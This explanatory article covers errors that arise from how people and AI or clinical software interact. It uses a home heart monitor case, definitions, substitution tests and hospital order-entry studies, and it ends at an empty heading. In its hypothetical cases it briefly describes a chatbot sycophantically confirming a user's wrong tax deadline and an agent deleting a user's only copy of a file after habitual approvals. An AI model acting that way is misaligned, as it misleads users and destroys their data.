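# Errors that arise from human-AI interaction rather than from faults in the model

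## What an error of interaction is

An interaction error arises from the way a person and a system work together, when both perform as specified. In artificial intelligence (AI), the system is usually a trained model and the software around it. The person and the system may interact through an interface, a conversation or a workflow (the order of tasks, checks and handovers within which people use the system). Engineers and health researchers have studied such errors for decades, mostly under other names. Correct diagnosis matters because an organisation that blames the model will retrain it, one that blames the user will write a warning, and either remedy may leave the cause in place.

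### A normal reading during a heart attack

Several people used an over-the-counter heart monitor while they were having a heart attack, and the device displayed "normal sinus rhythm". Macquarie University's *AI enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* (2023), which summarises a review of incident reports to the US Food and Drug Administration, cites this as an example of harm. The device could not detect heart attacks, and its maker had not offered it for that purpose. The university says some users delayed seeking care because of the result, but the reports firmly establish this for only one, a person with a completely blocked coronary artery.

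Sinus rhythm is the regular beat set by the heart's natural pacemaker. A monitor of this kind records the heart's electrical signal through the skin, and its software classifies the recording as one of a few rhythms. In a heart attack, a blocked artery deprives part of the heart muscle of blood, but the heart can keep beating regularly while that part dies.

The manual for a comparable product suggests how narrow the specification is. In Apple's *ECG app Instructions for Use*, which covers the heart-rhythm function of the Apple Watch, a sinus rhythm result from a 30-second recording means that the heart is beating in a uniform pattern at 50 to 99 beats per minute. In a trial with about 546 people, the app had a specificity of 99.3% for sinus rhythm on the recordings it could classify, judged against a cardiologist's reading of a full 12-lead recording. Apple also warns that the app cannot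 check for signs of a heart attack. The monitor in the case met this kind of specification. As far as anyone can tell from the reports, the rhythm was regular and the software classified it correctly, so a more accurate classifier would have displayed the same words.

The user's reasoning is also easy to follow. Someone with chest pain wants to know whether anything is wrong with their heart, and their device, which is made to examine the heart, displays the word "normal". To see that the result leaves the question open, they must know that a normal rhythm doesn't rule out a problem with blood supply, and remember this while frightened and in pain. Apple's caution about heart attacks appears near the end of a ten-page manual, in a list that also covers metal detectors and operating temperatures. The maker of the monitor in the case pointed to its labelling and attributed the events to use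 error. That description is fair, but the warning also shows that the maker had foreseen the mistake.

### The terms

A component failure occurs when a part of the system, such as the model, does not meet its specification. It would have been a component failure if the monitor had displayed "normal sinus rhythm" for a recording of atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that such devices are meant to detect. In an interaction error, every part meets its specification, and the person does what one could reasonably expect of somebody with that training and information in that situation. This expectation is the nearest equivalent to an engineering specification for a person, and two competent investigators may disagree about it.

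They may also disagree about what the parts are. Ladkin (1999), in a report on classifying the components of complex systems, observed that whether a failure counts as a component failure or an interaction failure depends on how one divides the system. If an analyst treats the wording on the heart monitor's display as a component, and requires that lay users can tell from it what the device has checked, the heart monitor case becomes a component failure. Ladkin's observation seems right, and no definition will remove the difficulty. An analyst can limit it by naming the parts, and the specification for each, before deciding where the fault lies.

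Health informatics, the study of computing in health care, has a broader term: technology-induced error. Elizabeth Borycki and Andre Kushniruk gave it a definition with three sources, which Borycki, Kushniruk and Carvalho (2013), in *A Methodology for Validating Safety Heuristics Using Clinical Simulations*, repeat. Such errors arise from:

- the design and development of a technology;
- its implementation and customization, as when a hospital adapts a purchased system to its own wards;
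- the interactions between the technology in operation and the new work processes that its use brings about.

In *Safety and Precision AI for a Modern Digital Health System*, Borycki, Peute and colleagues (2025) add maintenance and the links between technologies, and apply the concept to AI. The AI safety issues they list range from unrepresentative training data to not explaining a tool's limits to its users.

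This breadth helps in collecting reports but makes it harder to attribute fault. A programming mistake that doubles a dose is a technology-induced error by the first source, but it is also a plain component failure. Most interaction errors belong under the third source, though design and implementation contribute to them. Someone chose the words on the monitor's display, for example. These errors all tend to stay hidden until people use the system for real work, so conventional software testing can miss them, as Borycki explains in *Technology-Induced Errors*. Borycki and colleagues ran into a related limit in their 2013 work. They had drawn up 38 rules for spotting unsafe features in health software, but an expert inspecting an electronic patient record could apply only 13. The other 25 needed a clinical simulation with realistic scenarios.

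In device safety, a use error is a user's act or omission that leads to a result the maker did not intend. The term does not imply that the user is to blame. The heart monitor case fits the definition, since the user relied on the device for something outside its purpose and stayed at home. But the term describes only the last step of the event, not the reason for it, and people easily take it as blame. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who studies accidents, has observed that when a system has human operators, they are the most likely to be blamed. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Reasons for Accidents* retells her example from the railways. In one seven-year period of the late nineteenth century, coupling trains by hand killed about 16,000 railroad workers and disabled 170,000. Managers attributed this to worker error, and the law eventually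 banned coupling by hand.

Automation bias means giving automated advice more weight than it merits, either by following it when it is wrong or by missing what it fails to flag. The heart monitor case seems to fit the second form, since the user did nothing after the device flagged no problem. But one incident cannot show whether bias was the cause, because people with chest pain often wait at home without any monitor. We would need to know what this person would have done without the reading, which requires the kind of comparison made in experiments on automation bias. Even if bias were found, the incident could still be an interaction error, since a display's design can encourage people to rely on it.

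"Unintended consequence" is a related term in the same literature, but it does not mean the same thing as "error of interaction". *The Extent and Importance of Unintended Consequences* (Ash, Sittig and colleagues, 2007) studied computerized provider order entry (CPOE), in which doctors enter their orders for drugs and tests directly into a computer. It distinguishes "unintended", which implies a lack of purposeful action, from "unanticipated", which means that nobody could forecast the result. The heart monitor's maker, for example, did not intend anyone to stay at home with a heart attack, but the labelling suggests that it anticipated the risk. Either kind of consequence can be good or bad, and many are not errors. The paper's categories include strong emotions among staff and shifts of power between professions. In its survey of 176 US hospitals, 88% of those who answered rated changes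 to workflow as moderately to very important, and 47% gave that rating to new kinds of error.

The other term, "e-iatrogenesis", is narrower. Ash, Kilo and colleagues (2012), in *Roadmap for Provision of Safer Healthcare Information Systems*, use it for harm to patients caused at least partly by the use of health information technology. *Reducing unnecessary testing in a CPOE system* describes a hospital where doctors ordered too many of one kind of blood test, but does not count the error as e-iatrogenesis because there was no evidence that it harmed patients.

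Defining these errors by their outcome seriously restricts an investigator. Another user of the heart monitor took a reading during a heart attack, saw nothing wrong in it, and called an ambulance two minutes later. The device and the misleading word were the same in both cases. The definition would include the first case and exclude the second, although the second is just as good evidence about the display.

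### Where the idea came from

In *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow sorted systems by two properties, complexity and coupling. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a summary for readers in health care, defines both. A system is complex when no single operator can immediately foresee what a given action will lead to. It is tightly coupled when a process, once begun, must finish within a certain time. In a system with both properties, a major accident becomes more likely as time passes, whatever steps people take to prevent it. Perrow contrasts this with a dam, which is tightly coupled but simple. When a dam fails, the cause is a failed component, and people can understand what went wrong even if they cannot stop it. He also argued that precautions add complexity and may therefore create new kinds of accidents. Princeton University Press' *Normal Accidents*, the publisher's description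 of the book, gives the example of Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. An alert added to prevent an interaction error could likewise create new errors.

A person alone with a heart monitor is hardly a complex system by this standard, and Perrow concentrated on accidents that begin with something failing. Leveson dropped that condition, telling the editors of Control, a trade magazine, that "increasingly, accidents are occurring even though nothing failed." She said the trouble arises in the system's design and in the interaction of its components. Her book, *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), sets out the theory at length. In a passage quoted in *System safety* (2018), she keeps component failure as one cause of accidents and adds what she calls component interaction accidents. She also treats safety as a problem of control, whereas engineers had treated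 it as one of reliability.

With the change from reliability to control, an investigator asks which limits on the whole system's behaviour had to hold and what was in place to enforce them, rather than how often each part breaks. For the heart monitor, one such limit might be that nobody with symptoms of a heart attack should delay seeking help because the monitor shows a normal rhythm. The algorithm had no bearing on that limit, the display worked against it, and only the labelling enforced it, though weakly.

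In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers of industrial plants automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, which tend to be the hardest. The operator must watch a process that almost never goes wrong, which people do badly, and must take over when it does, with skills that have faded for lack of practice. Home heart monitors divide the work in the same way. The software reads the heart rhythm, a task that once required a trained person. The user, who has no training, must make the harder judgement of what else might be wrong and whether to go to hospital.

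### Where the join can break

An interaction error can enter at four places, and an investigator who knows which one to look at has much less to search.

The first is what the user tells the system. In one of Macquarie University's examples, someone entered the wrong settings for a heart ultrasound. The signs of a leaking valve did not show, the diagnosis came late, and the patient later died. A chatbot's input is whatever the person thinks to mention, and it can be hard to tell whether the user left out a detail or the software misread what they wrote. Borycki and colleagues describe how a health advice chatbot that Britain's National Health Service deployed in 2018 misinterpreted what patients wrote and missed symptoms. The model failed if the symptoms were in the text, but the fault may lie in the interaction if the patients never mentioned them and the chatbot never asked.

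The second place an error can arise is in what the system shows. An accurate output can still mislead through its wording, its position on the screen or the lack of information the reader needs. Ash and colleagues describe juxtaposition errors, in which a clinician clicks on the name next to the intended one in a list of patients or drugs and enters the wrong order. The list is correct, and the software carries out the order it receives.

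The third place an error can arise is in how the user weighs the result. Trusting it too much is the familiar danger, but people can also discount good advice or follow only part of it. In another of Macquarie University's cases, dosing software recommended insulin together with carbohydrates, but the patient got only the insulin, and their blood sugar fell too low.

The last is how the surrounding work uses the result. Ash and colleagues describe an "illusion of communication" in hospitals, in which staff assume that once they enter information into the computer, the right person will see it and act on it. Each of them may do their own task properly while nobody makes sure the information gets from one person to the next.

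One incident can involve several of these places, and the heart monitor case arguably involves all four. The user could not tell the device about the pain, because its only input was an electrical signal. The device displayed a word that means less to a cardiologist than to a layperson, and the user relied on that word more than was warranted. The process around the device also lacked a step that makers of such products tend to assume. Apple's manual, for example, states that users should not act on a result without consulting a qualified professional. But a person alone at home with chest pain must first decide to call one, and the reading influenced that decision.

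## Deciding whether the model was at fault

To find out whether a model caused a failure, an investigator can first write down what counts as "the model" and what it should do, and then judge its output on the exact input it received. Finally, they can replace the model, the user and the interface in turn to see which change prevents the failure. Keeping to this order helps because someone who starts from the harm can nearly always find a specification that puts the fault where they expected it.

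### Fixing the specification and the boundary

The specification is whatever the developer had committed to at the time of the failure, in the manual, the published test results, the contract or the operator's written instructions to the model. A heart monitor's specification is a short list of the rhythms it should detect, with an accuracy for each. A chatbot's documents are usually much vaguer, and may leave open questions such as whether it should challenge a doubtful premise. The investigator then has to supply the requirement. This is legitimate if they record it as their own judgement, so that others can dispute it.

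Whether the model was at fault can depend on where its boundary is drawn, as Ladkin's observation about dividing up systems implies. For language models, a narrow boundary is easiest to work with. It includes the trained network and its text-generation settings, and excludes everything that prepares the input or presents the output, such as the operator's standing instructions, documents that a search step adds, and the screen.

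Whether the model was at fault can depend on which steps the investigator considers. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) tested a system in which a language model builds a small interface for the task, a simulated user (a language model that plays the user) fills it in, and the first model acts on the result. One interface had a cabin-class field that the user could not change, so it submitted the wrong class even though the user's goal was clear. Acting on the class it received would not be an error by the model, but the same model had built the faulty form, so an investigator who considers both steps will find a component failure.

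### Judging the output on its input

The model should be judged on the text it received, which may differ from what the user remembers typing. That text includes the standing instructions, any added documents, and whatever the system passed on from the earlier conversation. A reviewer who doesn't know how the case ended should then judge whether the output met the specification, because knowing about a bad outcome, such as a patient's death, can make almost any answer look negligent.

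Language models can answer the same input differently each time, so the reviewer needs several reruns as well as the original answer. A model that gives a dangerous answer once in twenty attempts is still at fault for that answer, even if the other nineteen are good. The reruns also provide a baseline for later tests. Without one, a later test may seem to have fixed the failure when the model only answered well by chance.

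An output that fails this review is a component failure. The substitution tests are still worth running, because they may show that something else should have caught the mistake.

### Replacing one part at a time

A substitution test replaces one element (the model, the user or the interface) while holding the others fixed, to see whether the failure disappears.

The easiest test is to replace the model, since anyone with the logs can send the same input to a different one. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) took 2,000 single-message conversations from a public collection of ChatGPT transcripts from 2023 and 2024 and sent the users' original prompts to four newer models. The share of conversations that an AI annotator marked as failures fell from 41.7% to under 10%. They left out longer conversations because they could not assume that simulated user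 replies would be valid. The same problem arises when investigating a single conversation, because once the new model gives a different response, the rest of the transcript no longer shows what the user would have done.

If the failure disappears when a better model is used, the original model may still have met its specification. A monitor that could detect heart attacks would have helped the person with the blocked artery, but the maker had never offered one. If the failure persists with several good models, the model probably isn't the cause, unless they all share a weakness.

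The replacement user should come from the same population as the original, with the same training and information. A cardiologist would not have taken "normal sinus rhythm" as an all-clear, but that shows only that knowledge helps. Testing just one ordinary user also proves little. For tests before a device goes on sale, the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) recommends at least 15 participants from each user group. Lay people and professionals count as separate groups, and the maker's employees should not normally take part. If most participants repeat the mistake, it is hard to argue that the original user was careless. If hardly any do, something about that user or that moment mattered, and the investigator should find out what it was before calling the mistake a lapse.

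In an interface substitution, the model stays the same while the wording, layout or controls change. *When Interfaces Speak* includes a test that isolates the interface. It kept each model's preparatory work fixed, had a different program build the interface, and then ran the same model on what came back. For the heart monitor, an investigator might run a simulated emergency in which some people see the original display and others see "Regular rhythm. This device cannot detect a heart attack." If more of the second group call an ambulance, the original display contributed to the error, because the classifier was the same for both groups. A new interface that asks the user for more information also changes the model's input, so a good result shows that asking would have helped, but not that the old display misled anyone.

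Any one of the three substitutions can be enough to remove the same failure. This is probably true of the heart monitor case, since a more capable device, a better-informed user or a clearer display might each have prevented the error. The tests therefore identify changes that would prevent a failure, but calling the lack of one of them "the cause" requires a further argument about who should have done what.

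Researchers who study failures in teams of AI agents have met the same problem. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) defines a decisive error roughly as a step whose correction would have made the run succeed, and accepts that one run may contain several. When no single correction is enough, *DCFA* (2026) selects the one that reduces the failure most, whereas *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI* (2026) replays the run to list every minimal set of corrections that works, within a stated limit on size. The list seems more useful to an investigator because it includes the easy repairs and can show that two changes work only together. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) goes further and argues that several attributions of one failure can be valid at once, even when they name different agents.

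### The argument from specifications

The case for calling something an interaction error usually runs like this:

1. Every part met its specification, and the user acted reasonably.
2. Harm followed from using the parts together.
3. If no part's breach of its specification caused the harm, the way the parts fit together did.
4. So the cause lies in the join.

The investigator needs to judge the particular output, not just the model's average accuracy. A classifier specified as 99% accurate can misread one recording in a hundred and still meet its specification. If that misreading causes harm, the model's output was wrong, and the interaction had little to do with it. The investigator also needs to check that the use of the model caused the harm and didn't merely precede it, which is hard to establish from a single incident like the heart monitor case.

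The serious objection is to the third premise, on the grounds that a product is defective if its maker can foresee that users will misread it, and that a specification that ignored those users was a bad one. The law can treat such a product as defective. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect, and a court must consider its presentation, labelling and reasonably foreseeable use. The directive covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026.

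Device-safety standards answer the objection by requiring makers to design for foreseeable use. *Medical devices* (2020), the International Electrotechnical Commission's usability standard IEC 62366-1, counts both correct use and use error as "normal use". Only "abnormal use" falls outside what the maker must assess and reduce. Abnormal use is a deliberate act or omission, such as sabotage or reckless use, that violates normal use and that no further reasonable change to the interface could control. A maker therefore cannot dismiss a mistake by showing that the user departed from the manual.

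According to the Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, IEC 62366-1 covers the "good user", who means well but forgets, overlooks or misunderstands things. The companion standard on risk management, ISO 14971, also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, even when it is deliberate. The institute's example is a patient who shares a single-use lancet with the family, against the instructions.

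If a maker follows the IEC process, the device's usability is presumed to be acceptably safe unless objective evidence shows otherwise. That evidence can come from after the device goes on sale, and an incident report may qualify. The FDA guidance ranks design changes as the best remedy, followed by protective measures such as alerts. It ranks warnings and training last because users must remember them and may not have the manual to hand. The heart monitor's maker had pointed to its labelling, which belongs to this last group.

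The objection therefore holds against the product and its maker. If ordinary users predictably misread a display, the specifications were incomplete, even if every part met them. But the objection does not refute the narrower claim that the model did its job and that retraining it to do the same job better would not have helped. A defective product can contain a sound model. FDA's definition of use error also allows for mixed cases, since it requires only that device failure was not the sole cause. Classifying a failure as an interaction error helps locate the repair but does not determine who should pay for the harm.

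Most chatbots are not medical devices, so IEC 62366-1 does not bind their makers. An investigator can still ask the standard's central question of what a well-meaning user would predictably do with this output.

### Three hard cases

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the usual adult dose of ibuprofen for a headache, and the chatbot answers correctly. The user takes a blood thinner, which makes ibuprofen risky, but doesn't mention it, and the chatbot doesn't ask. Any one of three substitutions would probably prevent the error: a model that asks about other medicines, a user who knows to mention them, or a form with a box for them.

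Whether the model was at fault depends on whether the specification required it to ask. If the documents leave this open, a fair standard is what a competent person in that role would do. A pharmacist would ask, so by that standard this is a component failure. It would be an interaction error if nobody could have thought to ask about the missing fact. Models' abilities also matter, and they are changing. In Potts and Sudhof's comparison, the annotators flagged 39.5% of the original responses for answering without clarifying the request, against 21.7% for the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. Failing to ask is therefore partly a weakness that better models reduce. Asking more questions is not always better, though, because people stop reading them carefully.

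Suppose a user writes that their tax return is due at the end of the month, when it is due on the fifteenth, and asks for a plan. The model agrees and draws up a sensible schedule that misses the deadline. User substitution is misleading here. A user who knew the date would have had no trouble, which makes the original user look like the cause. But people often consult a chatbot because they are unsure, so mistakes like this are ordinary input. If the model confirmed the wrong date, it stated something false, and the model is at fault under any specification that requires accuracy.

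To help explain why it happened, the investigator can ask for the deadline in a fresh conversation, without the user's claim. If the model gives the fifteenth, it could produce the right date but deferred to the user, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. If it gives the wrong date again, it lacked the fact. If the model never confirmed the date and only planned around it, the case is closer to the ibuprofen one, and the investigator has to judge whether the model should have noticed the error.

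In the last case, an AI agent asks permission before each change to a user's files. The user approves two hundred harmless changes and then, without reading the confirmation prompt, approves the deletion of a folder that held the only copy of a file. If the user's instructions had ruled out such a deletion, the model made the first error and the prompt then failed to catch it. If the deletion was reasonable given the information the model had, and the prompt described it accurately, there is a strong case that the error arose from the interaction.

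Habitual approval is foreseeable. Prictor (2022), in *Where Does Responsibility Lie?*, cites findings that clinicians ignore or disable alerts in 49% to 96% of cases, even though warnings about drug interactions generally mean that the software is working correctly. Such approval is also hard to call abnormal use, since the user has not deliberately disregarded anything. A test that substitutes another user must choose one with the same history of approvals, because a new user would read a prompt that someone on their 201st approval might skip. The most informative test changes the interface so that it interrupts only for actions that the user cannot undo. This fits *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which found from 695 incidents that what users could see, stop and undo depended on the agent's configuration, not on the model. Even when an interface induces the error, Prictor thinks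 it would be hard to hold developers liable in Australia, partly because causation is difficult to prove.

### Who names the cause

People's interests and habits can influence these judgements. *Differential Perceptions of What Constitutes a Medical Error* (Koppel, Kuziemsky and colleagues, 2023) argues that the cause people name for an error with hospital software depends on their role. Vendors tend to blame users and the staff who installed the system, citing poor training, local modifications or late upgrades. Departments within one hospital blame each other. The paper's account of vendors rests partly on its writers' own experience, but it also cites a review that Koppel worked on, which examined medication-error reports from six sites. The review linked 79.5% of the errors related to computerized order entry to weak software design and protections. It considered errors that the software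 had failed to prevent as well as errors it had helped to cause, so the figure does not measure how often the software malfunctioned.

*Perceptual Gaps Between Clinicians and Technologists on Health Information Technology-Related Errors* (Ndabu, Mulgund and colleagues, 2021) reports a small study in which five clinicians and six IT professionals classified the causes of the same 12 errors. The IT professionals mostly blamed the technology, while the clinicians pointed to people, processes and circumstances. That is nearly the opposite of what one would expect from Koppel's vendors, although these IT professionals were discussing published cases and had no product to defend. Perhaps each group names the causes it knows how to change. When the error was an entry in the wrong patient's chart, the IT professionals wanted to allow only one open chart at a time, while the clinicians wanted to keep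 several open and make the mistake easier to notice. An investigator would do well to collect both groups' views before either hears the other's.

Blame can also fall on the person closest to the accident. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because the operator takes the blame while the technology keeps its reputation. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot handed over control as designed, and the pilots mishandled a recoverable stall. American news coverage focused on the pilots. Elish points out that, under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Under that rule, any failure after the handover counts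 as the pilot's. An investigator who argues from specifications makes the same mistake if they accept the maker's specification for the machine but invent a demanding one for the person.

Elish does not claim that this always happens. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, gave patients massive overdoses, the press blamed the computer. The software was at fault, the operators had no way to see it, and the story broke only after months of inquiry. People also do not always blame the human more than the AI. In an experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants on average rated the AI as more of a cause than the human (73 against 60) but blamed the two about equally (65 and 62). These averages do not show how much blame varied between the experiment's three conditions, which was a great deal.

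The opposite risk is that "interaction" becomes an excuse for a weak model. Developers may find that diagnosis comfortable, since it seems to blame nobody and leaves the model alone. Potts and Sudhof's results are a good reason to be suspicious of it. When they changed only the model and left the users' prompts as vague as before, total failures fell by more than three quarters. One common failure in their data was the "silent mismatch", which looks like an interaction error because the AI answers a different question from the one the user meant and neither side notices. Silent mismatches were still among the most common kinds of failure after the change, but there were far fewer failures overall. The annotator, Claude Opus 4.6, was also one of the four new models, which may have biased the comparison in the new models' favor, though probably not enough to explain such a large drop.

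Investigators should attribute an error to the interaction only when they have positive evidence, ideally that changing the interface or workflow prevents the failure while the model stays the same. Failing to find a fault in the model is not enough, especially when its specification is so loose that almost any output would meet it.

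## Observing people at work with the system

Evidence that an interface or workflow caused a failure usually starts with watching people use it. A log may record that a doctor ordered 10 milligrams of a drug, but not that the doctor took the number from a list of what the pharmacy had in stock, or that a reminder about the same patient sat on a paper chart the doctor never opened. Hospital researchers learned to find such details by following staff, questioning them, and staging the work in simulations. Their early studies dealt with software for ordering drugs, most of it far simpler than today's AI.

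### Drug ordering in a Philadelphia hospital

Koppel, Metlay and colleagues (2005), in *Role of Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems in Facilitating Medication Errors*, studied a 750-bed teaching hospital that had used the same ordering system since 1997. Ross Koppel, a sociologist, began with 14 open-ended interviews with house staff (doctors in training) about stress and the sources of prescribing errors. The team then ran five focus groups and shadowed 16 doctors and nurses at work. They also watched three pharmacists review orders, and interviewed managers, nurses and senior doctors. They based questions for the focus groups on the interviews, and used the focus groups to help decide what to look for on the wards. They wrote their questionnaire only after the interviews and focus groups, and 261 house staff (88% of those eligible) completed it.

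The ordering system turned out to be a source of error, which the team had not expected. They believe they would have missed it without open-ended questions. A questionnaire written at the start would probably have asked about tiredness and workload instead.

The researchers identified 22 ways in which the system made a medication error more likely. Ten were information errors, which arose because the hospital kept its data in several systems that did not share it. The other 12 were flaws in the human-machine interface, where the software's rules did not match how people worked. For example, a team might decide late in the evening to give a drug "tomorrow" at 7 am. If the intern entered the order after midnight, "tomorrow" meant a day later than the team intended, and the patient waited an extra 24 hours.

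The questionnaire asked how often some of these risks had come up in the previous three months:

| What house staff reported | At least once | A few times a week or more |
|---|---|---|
| Used the display to find a low dose of an unfamiliar drug | 73% | 38% |
| Used the display to find the dose range of an unfamiliar drug | 82% | 41% |
| Cancelled a drug hours late because the display was fragmented | 51% | 22% |
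| Saw a gap in antibiotic treatment because reapproval came late | 83% | 40% |
| Could not quickly tell which patient they were ordering for | 55% | 23% |
| Were unsure of a patient's drugs because of multiple displays | 72% | 46% |
| Had trouble specifying a drug or ordering one off the hospital's list | 92% | 55% |

The paper's abstract overstates these results. It states that three quarters of the house staff reported each risk and that the risks occurred at least weekly. For four of the seven risks above, fewer than three quarters reported even a single occurrence, and at most 55% reported any one risk as occurring a few times a week. The questionnaire also covered delays while the system was down, which 84% had experienced, but a crash is a component failure that can be found without observing people at work.

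The first two rows of the table have the same cause. A pharmacy might stock only 10-milligram units of a drug whose usual dose was 20 or 30 milligrams. The ordering screen listed what the pharmacy stocked, so it displayed 10 milligrams. A junior doctor who seldom prescribed the drug saw that number beside its name and took it for the usual dose or the smallest effective one. The doctor ordered 10 milligrams, and the software accepted the order because the quantity was valid. A pharmacist reviewed every order, but a low dose can look deliberate, since some patients need less. If nobody questioned it, the patient got a half or a third of the usual dose.

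The system met its specification here, with an accurate stock list that the screen reproduced correctly. The doctor made an inference that many people would make from a number shown while choosing a dose. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), which funded the study, described this as "an inappropriate use of the data", which shifts the fault towards the doctor. That is hard to accept when about two fifths of the house staff were doing it several times a week. A label reading "stock size", with the usual dose next to it, would probably have prevented most of these errors. However, the survey asked only whether people used the display this way, so it did not establish how many doses were wrong.

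### The critics and later work

Chin (2005), in *Technology can cause medication errors, study finds*, reported objections raised within weeks of the study. The study covered one hospital and a system whose first version dated from the late 1960s. The system's maker had stopped selling it in the late 1990s and said its successor addressed many of the shortcomings. David Bates, a physician whose own research had found that order entry cut medication errors by up to 80%, objected that nobody had measured whether the system increased or decreased errors overall.

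Koppel conceded that many newer systems lacked the particular problems his team had found, but said he had seen newer ones create their own errors for the same reasons. Bates's objection, that paper charts also cause errors, is more important. The team acknowledged that they had no comparison with paper, so their study doesn't show whether a hospital should buy an ordering system. That requires counting the errors a system causes against those it prevents, which *The safety of electronic prescribing* (2013) was designed to do with an audit of 629 admissions at two Sydney hospitals. An investigator tracing a single failure doesn't need that count, because the stock-size mechanism can mislead a doctor even in a hospital where the software prevents far more errors than it causes.

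Later work suggests that the age of the system is a weak explanation. Redwood, Rajakumar and colleagues (2011), in *Does the implementation of an electronic prescribing system create unintended medication errors?*, studied an English hospital whose clinical and technical staff had built their own system to suit local practice. Even there, 73 of 485 reported medication incidents arose from the interaction between staff and the system, and would not have occurred without the system. In about half of the 73, a nurse gave a drug but no electronic signature appeared in the record, either because the nurse had not entered it or, as some nurses insisted, because the system had not registered it. Staff on the next shift sometimes read the blank as a missed dose and gave the drug again, or tried to until the patient or a relative stopped them.

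### Errors at the screen and errors between people

Ash, Berg and Coiera (2004), in *Some Unintended Consequences of Information Technology in Health Care*, had already divided such errors into those that happen while a person enters or retrieves information and those that happen in the communication and coordination the system is supposed to support. They called them silent errors and interpreted them using information science, sociology and cognitive science. Koppel and colleagues pointed out that this work was entirely qualitative and gave no idea of how common the errors were. The division is still useful because the two groups of errors need to be observed in different ways.

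An observer can catch errors of entry and retrieval by sitting beside one user. In Philadelphia, an observer could have seen why doctors sometimes opened the wrong patient's file. The system listed patients alphabetically rather than by room or medical team, so similar names appeared together, in small type. Some later screens omitted the patient's name. Doctors could need up to 20 screens to see all of one patient's drugs.

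Coordination errors, such as the gaps in antibiotic treatment, are harder to see by watching one person. The hospital generally approved antibiotics for three days, and the house staff were supposed to ask for an extension before the third day. On the second day, someone put a reminder sticker on the patient's paper chart. But the house staff mostly used the electronic chart when they ordered drugs, so they missed the sticker, the approval lapsed, and the antibiotic stopped. Some gaps continued indefinitely because nobody could tell whether a colleague had stopped the drug on purpose. An observer at the doctor's terminal would have seen nothing go wrong, because the error was an order the doctor never wrote. To find it, the observer had to follow the prescription from person to person for three days.

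Responsibility can also shift between people without anyone deciding that it should. The Philadelphia system displayed allergy information only after a doctor had ordered the drug. House staff said that this timing encouraged them to leave allergy checks to the pharmacists. Interviews are a good way to discover such shifts, because the screen doesn't show who people assume is checking.

### Similar software in Pittsburgh and Seattle

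Two children's hospitals installed the same commercial ordering system and reported different changes in mortality. The Pittsburgh hospital introduced it everywhere within six days. In *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation*, Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005) studied children transferred there from other hospitals. In the 13 months before the change, 39 of 1,394 died (2.80%), compared with 36 of 548 (6.57%) in the five months after it. After adjustment for other influences on mortality, the odds of death were 3.28 times as high as before (95% confidence interval 1.94 to 5.55).

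*Computerized Provider Order Entry Implementation* (Del Beccaro, Jeffries and colleagues, 2006) compared mortality in a Seattle children's intensive care unit during the 13 months before and the 13 months after it introduced computerized order entry. Across 2,533 admissions, mortality fell from 4.22% to 3.46%, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 284 of these patients had come from another facility, and their mortality fell from 9.6% to 6.29%, which was also not a significant change.

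The Pittsburgh hospital changed much more than its software when it introduced order entry. *Perceived Increase in Mortality After Process and Policy Changes* (Schneider, Spooner and colleagues, 2006), a letter to the journal, lists the other changes. Staff could no longer send orders until a child had arrived and been registered. The hospital began dispensing drugs from a central pharmacy instead of a satellite one. Nurses and doctors were further apart while doctors wrote orders, and roles changed across the hospital. Any of these changes could dangerously delay a drug that a child needs within minutes.

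Counting medication errors would probably not have revealed such a delay. MDedge, a medical news site, reports that Han's team cited an earlier study from their hospital that found a significant improvement in adverse drug events after the system arrived. If both findings are right, the orders became safer while something else about the change put transferred children at risk.

Seattle had the advantage of installing its system second, and leaders from both hospitals worked together beforehand. Del Beccaro and colleagues, the Seattle team that studied the installation, concluded that careful design, implementation and support can reduce the risk of introducing new technology, even in intensive care.

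The two hospitals used the same software with different workflows, but their patients also differed, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of workflow. Before either installation, transferred children in the Seattle study died at more than three times the rate of those in the Pittsburgh study. The Pittsburgh follow-up also lasted only five months and began in autumn, when the mix of illnesses may differ from the yearly average. *Impact of CPOE on mortality rates* (Ammenwerth, Talmon and colleagues, 2006) brought together comments from seven experts, who concluded that the studies did not contradict each other but were "almost non-comparable". Even within Pittsburgh, nobody can separate the effects of changes that arrived together.

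The contrast supports the modest conclusion that this software does not triple the odds of death wherever a hospital installs it. Seattle's percentages for transferred children fit 12 deaths among 125 before the change and 10 among 159 after it. A rough calculation from those counts, unadjusted for how ill the children were, gives an odds ratio of 0.63, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.26 to 1.5. That interval is compatible with a large benefit or a moderate harm, but not with an increase like Pittsburgh's.

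Later results from other hospitals were more favourable. Fierce Healthcare's *California study* describes a 20% fall in mortality at Stanford's children's hospital, though the researchers could not be sure that order entry was responsible. Lyons, Sward and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of computerized provider order entry (CPOE) on length of stay*, also found lower mortality among 66,186 patients at one medical centre, after controlling for 17 other factors. Like the Pittsburgh study, both compared a hospital with its own past, so they share its main weakness, which is that other changes at the hospital may have affected the results.

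Workflow remains the most plausible explanation for what happened in Pittsburgh, but mortality figures can't confirm it. An observer could have come closer to confirming it by following a few dozen transferred children before and after the change and noting the times of arrival, registration, first order and first dose. That would have shown which step had become slower, perhaps early enough to fix it.

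### Running a clinical simulation

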